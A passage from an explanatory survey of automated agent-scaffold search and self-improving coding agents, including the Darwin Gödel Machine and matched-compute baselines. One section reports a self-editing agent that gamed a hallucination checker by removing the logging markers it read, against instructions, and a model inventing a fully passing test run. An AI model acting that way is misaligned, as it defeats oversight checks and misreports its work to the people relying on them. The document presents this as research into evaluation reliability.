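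Sengupta and Wang are hopeful because 81 of the 89 tasks were solved under at least one of the combinations they ran. They read the gap between 17 and 81 as room for a better configuration. But each combination also gave the executor another attempt, and more attempts raise pass@k even when the scaffold stays fixed. To know how much of the gap the scaffold explains, they would have to run one combination as many times as they ran all the combinations in total.

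HARBOR was better at finding faults. It counts how often each feature activates, which exposed both silent features that the manual rounds had missed. An evaluator arguing that a model lacks an ability could use the same check, since a scaffold can hide an ability when one of its features never runs.

### Comparing the four

The table lists resource use in different units because the researchers report it differently. HARBOR's figure leaves out the manual rounds whose results its search started from, and the token count for Meta-Harness covers logs, not the whole run.

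| Method | Search space | What proposes the next design | Feedback it uses | Cost of a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta Agent Search (2024) | Any agent that fits in one Python function | GPT-4, reading an archive of all past designs | Code and scores; error messages after a crash | 25 to 30 iterations; about $300 to $500 |
| AFlow (2024) | Prompts and connecting code, with ready-made operators | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing a workflow that a selection formula picks | Scores, past changes to that workflow, wrong answers | Up to 20 rounds, with five runs on the search problems in each |
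| Meta-Harness (2026) | Any single-file Python scaffold | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, free to build on any earlier design | Code, scores and full execution traces of every earlier design | About 60 scaffolds in a few hours; up to 10 million tokens of logs per evaluation |
| HARBOR (2026) | About 40 switches and settings of an existing scaffold | A statistical model, with no language model | Pass rates and counts of how often each feature ran | About 3.5 passes over 89 tasks, or roughly 7 hours and 5 million tokens |

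## How do coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold work?

In Meta Agent Search, AFlow and Meta-Harness, the meta-agent never changes its own code. A coding agent can, because its scaffold is a folder of program files and its job is to edit such files. It can fix a fault in its own scaffold much as it would fix the date bug. Executor M with the current scaffold Hₜ writes Hₜ₊₁, then M with Hₜ₊₁ writes Hₜ₊₂. A scaffold that makes the agent a better programmer in general should also make it better at writing the next scaffold, and researchers hope that such gains will compound.

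### From proof to test

In papers from 2003 and 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself. The program searches for changes to its own code and accepts one only when it has a formal proof that the change is beneficial.

Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model. A test-running tool might seem an obvious improvement, but one that suits one project may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replace the proof with a test: the agent edits itself, and the new version tries to solve programming tasks from a benchmark. (The team includes all three authors of Meta Agent Search.)

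A test score only estimates an agent's true success rate. If that rate is 40%, the score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a looser standard for accepting changes than Schmidhuber's design. It keeps a new version in its archive if the version runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores affect how likely each version is to become a parent and which agent wins at the end.

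### The loop

The search starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools, a shell and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model diagnoses a failure. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the faulty patch, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue.
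3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the issue and changes its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit a codebase, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it still works.

The loop picks agent i as a parent with a probability proportional to the weight

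wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the agent's score as a fraction and nᵢ the number of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds an agent at 50% with four children, one at 40% with none and one at 20% with none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047, so the loop picks them with probabilities of about 24%, 65% and 11%. It prefers a good agent that it has not explored to the best one, and it never quite gives up on the worst.

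### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and 80 on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. The executor was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and o3-mini on Polyglot. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for Meta Agent Search.

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, measured entirely on tasks that were also used to guide the search. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. If the agents solved as many of the 50 in the full run as they had before, their scores on the other 175 rose from about 14% to about 29%. That would be a gain of about 14 points on unseen exercises, compared with 24 on the search tasks.

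A search that shows private tests to its diagnosing model could also leak answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. Testing an agent on a benchmark that its search never used gives better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent from the Polyglot search. The gain was small in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

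Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The agents gave themselves an editor that can show selected lines and replace a single passage. They also learned to make several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and to have a model choose the best, which uses more compute. Details of the code mattered, as when two agents wrote finer editing tools in different ways. One added separate modes for editing by line and by token, with a validation step. The other replaced a passage if it occurred exactly once in the file and otherwise returned an error. Many of the later improvements descended from this simpler tool.

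Zhang and colleagues also ran the scaffolds with other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, which again include the search tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. Claude 3.5 scored 20.0% with the starting scaffold, so an evaluator who used only that scaffold would have seen no progress between the two models. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored almost ten points higher than Claude 3.5.

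The Polyglot scaffold transferred much less well. It had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three exercises each. These small gains suggest that the search had mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not, although Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalise across models.

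### Does the self-improvement matter?

The team ran three reduced versions of the method to find out which parts produce the gains. The scores are from the search tasks, where the starting agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
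| No archive; always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress because each bad edit hampered every later one. The winning SWE-bench lineage includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. When the starting agent made every edit, much as a fixed meta-agent does in Meta Agent Search, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement accounts for at most the other 11 points gained in the full run, which cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the run with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues do report one direct sign that the agents got better at editing themselves. About 51% of the children in the full run could still edit code, against 32.5% when the starting agent did the editing. They also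 repeated the full Polyglot search three times and got an average score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the fixed-editor run on that benchmark is probably not just luck. It is unclear how much of the lead a fixed editor could have closed with a bigger budget.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to target a specific fault. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it invented an entire test run in which every test passed.

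To detect imitated tool calls, the team had the scaffold insert special markers into its log whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The team scored each agent from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned one point if its logs showed no imitation, and only then could it earn a second for using tools in every model call. The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves.

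Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 without evading the checker. Its lineage improved the logging and then tried strategies such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker found no markers and so reported no imitation, although the model still invented tool results.

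The agent could not change the checker, but it could rewrite the code that produced the log the checker read. Zhang and colleagues saw less gaming when they hid the checking code from the agent, but hiding it did not eliminate the problem. In a capability test, the only guarantee a search offers is a lower bound on how capable the model can be made. Gaming breaks that guarantee because a gamed score can exceed anything the model could really do.

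### Choosing parents by their descendants

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison published *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) at about the same time. Their agent also solves programming tasks and edits its own code, but each round builds on the best version so far. Zhang and colleagues imitated this rule in the "always edits the best agent so far" row of the table. The result suggests that the archive helps, but it should be read with the same caution as AFlow's rerun of Meta Agent Search.

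Both rules assume that an agent that scores well now will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026), which has Schmidhuber among its authors, drops this assumption. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe it, the method judges a parent by the record of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. For each clade it counts the solved tasks S and the failed tasks F, draws a random number from the distribution

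Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

and expands the agent with the highest draw. The parameter κ sets how much the draws vary. Suppose agent A solved 10 of its 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 80, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 50 of 80. A has the better score of its own, but its clade solved 30 of 100 tasks and B's solved 58, so the method almost always expands B.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also differs in how it tests agents. At each step, it either creates a new agent or runs an existing one on one more task, rather than giving every child the same set of tasks. It creates an agent only when Nᵅ is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of task attempts so far. With α = 0.6, for example, 200 attempts would allow about 24 agents.

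### Giving the editor something to compare

The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, keeps this way of choosing parents but changes what the editing agent sees. In the earlier systems, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task, and the agent cannot tell whether the failure reveals a general weakness or a quirk of the task. The new system adds two kinds of comparison, both from logs it already has. In a "reaction-norm mutation", the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks to find a recurring fault. In a "cross-lineage hybridization", it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what the other did differently and builds that habit into its own code, without copying the other agent's files.

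Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has L = 100 parts, each either right or broken, and a task needs k = 5 particular parts to work. After one failure caused by one broken part, the editor has five suspects and picks the right one 20% of the time. If two tasks failed because of the same part, the suspects are the parts that both tasks need, and their expected number is

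1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1) = 1 + 16/99 ≈ 1.16

so the editor finds the fault at least 86% of the time. The argument assumes that the two failures share a cause, which the editor cannot know in advance. The simulations built on this model take the advantage of comparisons as an input, and when Liu and colleagues set the advantage to zero, the new system performs like its predecessor. Only experiments with real agents can show whether comparisons do help.

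In those experiments, both systems used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and started from the same scaffold. Each got 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits, and they used similar numbers of tokens per step on average. The last two rows of the table show how the scaffolds from the Polyglot search performed, with no further editing, on harder and more multilingual variants of SWE-bench.

| Benchmark (60-task subsets) | Did the search use these tasks? | Starting scaffold | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
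| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polyglot | Yes | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

On the subset of Polyglot used for the search, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The headline claim, a rise from 50.8% to 93.3%, compares the starting score on that subset with the final score on the full benchmark (210 of 225), which includes the subset. The overlap seems to have done little to inflate the final score, because the two final scores imply about the same rate on the exercises not used in the search.

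A larger doubt is whether the winning agent could run the tests that determine its score. Three edits produced its scaffold. The first made the agent read the existing code and test files before writing anything. The second made it extract an exact list of function signatures and error messages from those files and check its work against the list. The third made it run the task's test suite and repair its solution up to five times. Liu and colleagues write that agents had no access to private tests during the search. But if the suite the winning agent runs contains the tests that determine the score, then 93.3% is a success rate after up to five rounds of correction, and comparing it with other systems' scores would be unfair. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores come from agents that never saw those test results, and the public leaderboard, from which Liu and colleagues take GPT-5's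 lower score, lets a model see them only once. As with AFlow's gain on MBPP, much of the rise probably comes from letting the agent run a test.

The evidence that both kinds of comparison help is also weaker than the final score suggests. The search reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, reached 77.9%. Either comparison alone therefore changed the score by only one or two tasks, while both together added fifteen points. The two might reinforce each other, or the full run might have been lucky. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, and a passage in the paper's appendix reports the result as 61.7% instead of 78.3%.

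The scaffolds also worked with other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% on the SWE-bench Verified subset with the starting scaffold and 75.0% with the one found by the search using Qwen. It reached 96.9% on full Polyglot. When Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialised in programming, ran the search, it improved its own SWE-bench score only from 33.3% to 41.7%, which Liu and colleagues had not expected. They attribute this to its weaker general reasoning, since a model can write a valid edit and still misunderstand why the agent failed. If they are right, a self-improving search underestimates a model that is good at the task but poor at diagnosing its own failures.

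### A model that works alone

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on o1 to find its faults. *Self-Harness*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, does not use a stronger model. This matters for the most capable models, for which no stronger meta-agent exists.

Each round begins by running the current scaffold on a set of tasks and grouping failed attempts that match on the final error, the behaviour behind it and the part that behaviour played in the failure. The same model, running under its current scaffold, then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system tests every edit on a held-in and a held-out set of tasks. The proposer sees evidence only from the held-in set, and the system uses only the scores from the held-out set. It accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises, then merges all accepted edits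 into the next scaffold.

The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were as follows.

| Model | Held-in, start | Held-in, end | "Held-out", start | "Held-out", end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% | 50.0% | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% | 57.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The second set is not strictly held out, because its scores help decide which edits are kept. The proposer receives no traces from those tasks, so it cannot write fixes specific to them, but selection still favours edits that happened to do well on them. The paper's most striking result is that scores rose on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. This is less surprising given the acceptance rule, which strongly favours that outcome by rejecting any edit that lowers the score on either set. An edit with no effect would pass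 roughly a quarter to a third of the time, assuming that chance raises and lowers scores equally often and exact ties are uncommon. Gains of 14 to 21 points are probably too large for luck alone, but only tests on tasks outside the loop could show how much of the gains would remain.

The accepted edits differed between models. MiniMax's edited scaffold made the agent create required output files early and stopped long, fruitless runs of tool calls. Qwen's checked for missing software in advance and blocked repeated failed commands. GLM-5's preserved environment settings from one shell command to the next. The system has no archive, and its edits may not replace the overall control structure, so it may well end at a local optimum.

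### What the agent cannot change

None of these systems changes the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they didn't try this because training is expensive. The searches therefore cannot show what a model would do after fine-tuning, which someone with the weights could also try.

The benchmark also stays fixed. Its tasks must be scored automatically, which restricts these searches to abilities that a program can check. The assumption that better scores mean better self-editing is most plausible for programming, since the edit is itself a programming task. An agent that searched for a better scaffold for planning laboratory work, for example, could improve at planning without getting better at changing its own code.

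In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent also cannot change the outer loop, including how the archive works and how parents are picked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept these parts fixed to save compute, and suggest that evolving them might need exponentially more. The diagnosis step is also outside the agent's own code. It uses a fixed prompt, written by a researcher, that tells o1 not to propose workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool. A compulsory test run, like the one in the Mendel Gödel Machine's winning scaffold, would go against that advice. The prompt therefore steers the search away from some designs that Python can express.

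## Does a search beat spending the same compute on repeated attempts?

A search runs the executor on the same tasks repeatedly, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts alone, as with HARBOR's 81 solved tasks. Measuring what the search adds requires running the original scaffold on the same budget. For example, a search that makes five passes over a benchmark has to be compared with five passes using the scaffold it started from.

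### How much better a new scaffold has to be

Take a task that the old scaffold solves with probability p on each attempt, and suppose that a test shows which attempts succeeded. Someone who makes K attempts solves the task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Someone else spends K − 1 attempts' worth of compute on finding a better scaffold and then makes a single attempt with it. The new scaffold's success rate p′ has to satisfy

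p′ > 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 30% and K = 5, the right-hand side is 83%, so even a scaffold that doubled the success rate to 60% would fall short. The search can beat repeated attempts more easily if the tasks it solved along the way also count. It then gets K attempts under K different scaffolds, and it does better if these are on the whole better than the old scaffold.

Reuse also favours the search, because the search uses compute once, while extra attempts use it on every task. Suppose a search uses as much compute as 500 attempts. If the resulting scaffold is used on 50 new tasks, the same compute would allow ten extra attempts at each. If it is used on 5,000, the same compute would allow only one extra attempt for every ten tasks, so a modest gain in p is enough for the search to do better.

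The repeated attempts should also get the same feedback as the search, because a search that uses test results after each pass has information that plain attempts lack.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing systems with different budgets. An evaluator can credit a system with a gain only if the system beats a baseline that used at least as much of each resource, and can rule out a gain if a baseline that used no more of any resource scored at least as well. Any other result leaves the question open, as when Hu and colleagues' ARC agent beat a hand-designed agent that made far fewer model calls.

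The budget should also include the compute used by the search. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing among 20 designs, none of which was a real improvement. Ignoring the search compute produced a false win in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% under a nested procedure.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the matched-budget comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark that repairs 28 of its 89 tasks. Every method started from a scaffold whose only tool was a shell and got five attempts per task (K = 5).

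- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts under the unchanged scaffold and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the scaffold, but each new attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
- **Scaffold evolution** runs every task once, has a meta-agent write a new scaffold for all the tasks on the basis of the logs, and repeats. The team used Agentic Harness Engineering, a 2026 system by Jiahang Lin and colleagues, and switched off the component that looks up scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark.
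- **Per-task revision** (the paper calls it "harness scaling") rewrites the scaffold after each attempt for one task alone. It leaves nothing that anyone could reuse on other tasks.

The executor also served as the meta-agent and wrote the summaries. Wang and colleagues tested three models and averaged two independent runs.

In the first experiment, no method had access to test results. With parallel sampling, the model itself chose among its five attempts. The table gives the share of tasks each method solved with its final answer.

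| Method, without test results | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 69.9% | 75.3% | 59.4% | 68.2% |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 69.3% |
| Scaffold evolution | 71.4% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Per-task revision | 76.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Parallel sampling helped every model. Scaffold evolution scored slightly below a single attempt on average and lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than five points. The meta-agent had only its own assessment of the logs to guide it, and Wang and colleagues conclude that revising a scaffold probably requires a reliable outside signal.

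In the second experiment, the methods received pass/fail feedback from the task's tests after each attempt, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed (pass@5).

| Method, with test results | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 69.9% | 75.9% | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 84.8% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 82.0% |
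| Sequential refinement | 90.4% | 93.3% | 77.6% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 83.2% | 89.3% | 64.6% | 79.0% |
| Per-task revision | 89.9% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score was 59.4% in one table and 56.9% in the other, although both measure the same thing. A difference of two or three points for one model therefore means little. But sequential refinement beat scaffold evolution for all three models, by an average of eight points.

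The gap between scaffold evolution and plain parallel sampling is less clear. It comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, whose solve rate was about ten points lower with evolved scaffolds, while the methods perform equally well for the two stronger models. Mini may be a poor meta-agent. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a model could be good at programming but bad at diagnosing its own failures. A stronger meta-agent might have designed better scaffolds for mini.

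Wang and colleagues also report pass@1 for this experiment, which was 82.0% for parallel sampling and 69.7% for scaffold evolution. This comparison is unfair to evolution because the test had already picked the successful attempt out of five for the parallel figure, so that figure is effectively pass@5. A more useful comparison is evolution's 69.7% against the 67.6% for one attempt under the starting scaffold. If the evolved scaffolds were much better designs, a single attempt with them should succeed much more often, but the gap is only about two percentage points.

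An evaluator who wanted the highest score on these 89 tasks would have done best to leave the prompts and tools unchanged and let the model retry with notes on its last failure. A retry loop is simple control code, so a search could in principle discover it.

### What the meta-agent changed

During scaffold evolution, the meta-agent made sensible edits. It usually began with rules in the prompt, such as producing the required files early and rechecking the task's constraints before finishing. When these stopped helping, it enforced them with code that reminded the agent how many turns remained, shortened long tool outputs, and blocked the agent from finishing while files were missing.

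Revising the scaffold for each task mostly added facts specific to that task. On a task that involved building a compiler, the agent had installed the wrong version of a dependency and lost time rebuilding. The revised scaffold specified the right version and allowed longer-running commands, and the third attempt passed. On a database recovery task, the agent had opened the damaged database before backing it up, which destroyed the data it needed. The revised scaffold included an instruction never to do that.

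A competent agent can often rediscover such facts within a single attempt, so Wang and colleagues think that storing them saves time on tasks the model can already solve but seldom turns a failure into a success. Some hard tasks stayed unsolved whatever the meta-agent wrote, and its accumulating instructions lengthened the prompt. Wang and colleagues give examples of several tasks that went from failure to success, but plain retries also produced many of those changes.

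### A split between search tasks and test tasks

Scaffold evolution is the only one of the four methods whose output can be reused on new tasks, so Wang and colleagues tested it separately. They divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 63.3% with the starting scaffold and 64.5% with the evolved one. GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average was 63.2% with either scaffold.

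Each of these changes is less than half a task out of 34. The result is good evidence against a large gain, but three models with two runs each give only about 200 attempts per side, so the comparison could have missed a true gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing among scaffolds that differ by a few points, so the search may have produced a slightly better scaffold than the one it returned.

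### Long games

Changing the scaffold worked better than keeping it fixed on two sets of games. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, with at most 2,000 actions per game. The score for a level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the agent needs, squared and capped slightly above human performance, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

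The team started from VISTA, a scaffold other researchers had built for these games. It shows the model raw images, lets it inspect pixels and keeps notes about the game. The team compared the original with a version without the notes and a version in which the model could also write its own tools, skills (reusable instructions) and hooks (rules that fire on certain events) while it played.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
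| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own coding agent, unchanged | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without notes | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA with notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with notes, tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full version raised both models' scores by about 80% over VISTA without notes. Opus scored higher with it on 19 of the 25 games and lower on four, so the gain does not come from a few lucky games.

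In the game tr87, the player has to match small symbols. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols' size, could not compare them reliably and started trying combinations one after another. After 1,415 actions it had cleared one of six levels, and its notes were a long list of failed combinations. With tools, it wrote a short program on its first turn that read the symbols exactly, and later another that compared them under rotation and reflection. It cleared all six levels in 256 actions. In lp85, a puzzle about rotating rings of tiles, Opus finished both with notes alone and with tools, but the last level took it 133 actions when it reasoned in words and 20 after it wrote a search program. The human baseline for that level is 159 actions.

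Models wrote about 11 tools per game with Opus and 20 with Terra, and used each about ten times. They almost never wrote hooks.

The budgets in this experiment match only in game actions. Thinking, writing tools and running them do not count toward the limit. Opus averaged 169 operations per game on its notes, skills and tools in the full version, compared with 24 when it had only notes. A comparison at equal tokens might show a smaller gain, although extra tokens would not have corrected Terra's visual errors in tr87 unless it could also read the pixels exactly.

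The experiment also differs from a search such as Meta-Harness. VISTA with a function for writing tools is a fixed scaffold that people designed, and the tools the model writes last only for the game in which it writes them. The 34-point difference for Opus shows how much one hand-built scaffold can add over another, as ARC Prize's results for Astra did, but not that an automated search would have found the better one.

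The gains on EdgeBench were smaller. Wang and colleagues used five of its tasks, in which the agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game such as NetHack or runs a simulated theme park. The baselines were Claude Code and Codex. The meta-agent could revise the scaffold after every three submissions or two hours, and revision time counted against the 12 hours, so this comparison was stricter. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score for Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and the score for GPT-5.4 rose from 45.9 to 49.8.

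Revision took several hours to improve GPT-5.4's results. After two hours, the model averaged 33 points with revision and 41 without it. The two were level after four hours, and revision was ahead by the end. If the evaluation had stopped after two hours, revision would have appeared to lower the score.

### Why games and not the terminal?

Wang and colleagues think Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better scaffold to help. Models already score high on it, a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks they can solve, and the remaining failures probably come from the model's reasoning. The games are harder and unfamiliar, so the agent has to adapt, and they return detailed feedback after each move or submission. Wang and colleagues also mention that current models may not yet be able to revise a whole scaffold, or may have trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

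This explanation fits the evidence that scaffolds matter most when they lack something the model needs, such as a memory or a way to read pixels. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. The game experiment used different models, starting scaffolds and kinds of feedback, and the team did not try to evolve one scaffold for all the games. Per-task revision, which did best on the games, had also done well on Terminal-Bench, finishing 1.5 points behind sequential refinement. Finding the cause would require varying difficulty, familiarity and feedback separately.

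The search on Terminal-Bench had a small budget of five scaffolds, compared with about 60 in a typical Meta-Harness run and 80 iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with ten attempts, but only for Opus 4.6. With test results, scaffold evolution solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, parallel sampling 88.7%, sequential refinement 93.1% and per-task revision 94.4%. Per-task revision led sequential refinement by about one task. On the held-out tasks, the evolved scaffold scored 63.0%, compared with 63.3% for the starting one.

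Longer searches can produce better scaffolds. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the overall scores of Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 rose at each step as the search budget grew from 24 hours and 10 iterations to 48 hours and 20 iterations. Repeated attempts also solve more tasks as the budget grows, so these gains alone don't show which is the better use of compute.

The Terminal-Bench result is also limited because it rests on one evolution framework, from which the team had deliberately removed one component. Meta-Harness, which lets a strong coding agent read all earlier logs, might have done better. The Terminal-Bench budget also excludes the compute used to edit the scaffold. Wang and colleagues say this is very small next to the compute used by an attempt, and point out that including it would only make evolution look worse. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives their conclusion some support. It separates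 out the share of a gain due to extra compute and finds that extra compute or overfitting explains much of the gain in many settings.

### Do earlier designs help the next one?

If a search learns from its earlier designs, later designs should be better than independent guesses. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested this on Meta Agent Search with GPT-4o as the meta-agent, GPT-3.5 as the executor and the same four question-answering benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used. They ran each search for 30 iterations and repeated it three times.

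The three versions of the search differ only in which designs the meta-agent is shown. In the original method, it sees every earlier design. In the "parallel" version, it sees only the seven hand-designed starting agents, so each new design is an independent guess. In the "evolutionary" version, it sees the seven best designs so far. The table gives held-out scores for the agent that did best on the search questions.

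| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Sees all designs | Sees starting agents only | Sees seven best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when it was shown every earlier design than when it was shown no new ones. Most of the difference comes from MGSM. On the other three benchmarks, independent guesses led by an average of only about one point, which is within the variation between runs. But two earlier results agree with this one: Hu and colleagues' search did better on MGSM with an empty archive, and in Lee and colleagues' control experiment, independent proposals did about as well as two structured search methods. The version that selected the best designs averaged 60.3 on the search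 questions, compared with 55.0 for the original, but it did no better than independent guessing on the held-out questions.

The designs also behaved alike. El and colleagues compared which questions each agent answered correctly. They had hoped that some agents would specialise, so that each question could go to the agent best suited to it, but most agents succeeded on much the same questions. Selecting the best designs as parents made them even more alike. Running several designs this similar is close to running one design several times. The main similarity measure exaggerates how alike strong agents are, because shared successes raise the score, but a second measure without that bias showed similar trends.

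### When the search pays for itself

A search has a fixed cost, and the agent it finds then has a running cost per question. El and colleagues compared the total cost per correct answer with that of the best starting agent. Let F be the cost of the search, c₁ and p₁ the designed agent's cost and accuracy per question, and c₀ and p₀ those of the starting agent. After n questions, the designed agent is cheaper per correct answer if

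(F + n·c₁) / (n·p₁) < c₀ / p₀

which rearranges to

n > F / (c₀·p₁/p₀ − c₁)

as long as the denominator is positive. Suppose the search costs $300, both agents cost one cent per question, and accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. The search then pays for itself after 300,000 questions. If the designed agent costs 1.1 cents or more per question, it never does, however many questions it answers.

In the experiments, the search paid for itself only on DROP and MMLU, after about 15,000 questions, and only in the version that made independent guesses. In all other cases, the gains in accuracy were too small to justify the cost of designing and running the agents. These figures depend on 2025 prices and an old executor. They also measure value for money, whereas someone testing for a dangerous capability may accept a high price for a small gain. But the money spent on the search could have bought more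 attempts, and these figures give a rough idea of how many the evaluator gives up.

### Teams of agents against a simple vote

Many automatically designed scaffolds are multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model take different roles and pass messages to one another. The natural comparison is self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers to the same question.

When all the agents read the same input, their messages cannot contain any information about the answer that was not already in that input. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this formally. Discussion can still help a model make better use of the input, but so can more attempts. Finding out which helps more takes a vote large enough to cost as much as the discussion. With K agents and T rounds in which each agent reads the others' last messages, the cost in tokens equals that of

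KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

single answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this is 23 answers, so comparing the debate with a vote among five would favour the debate.

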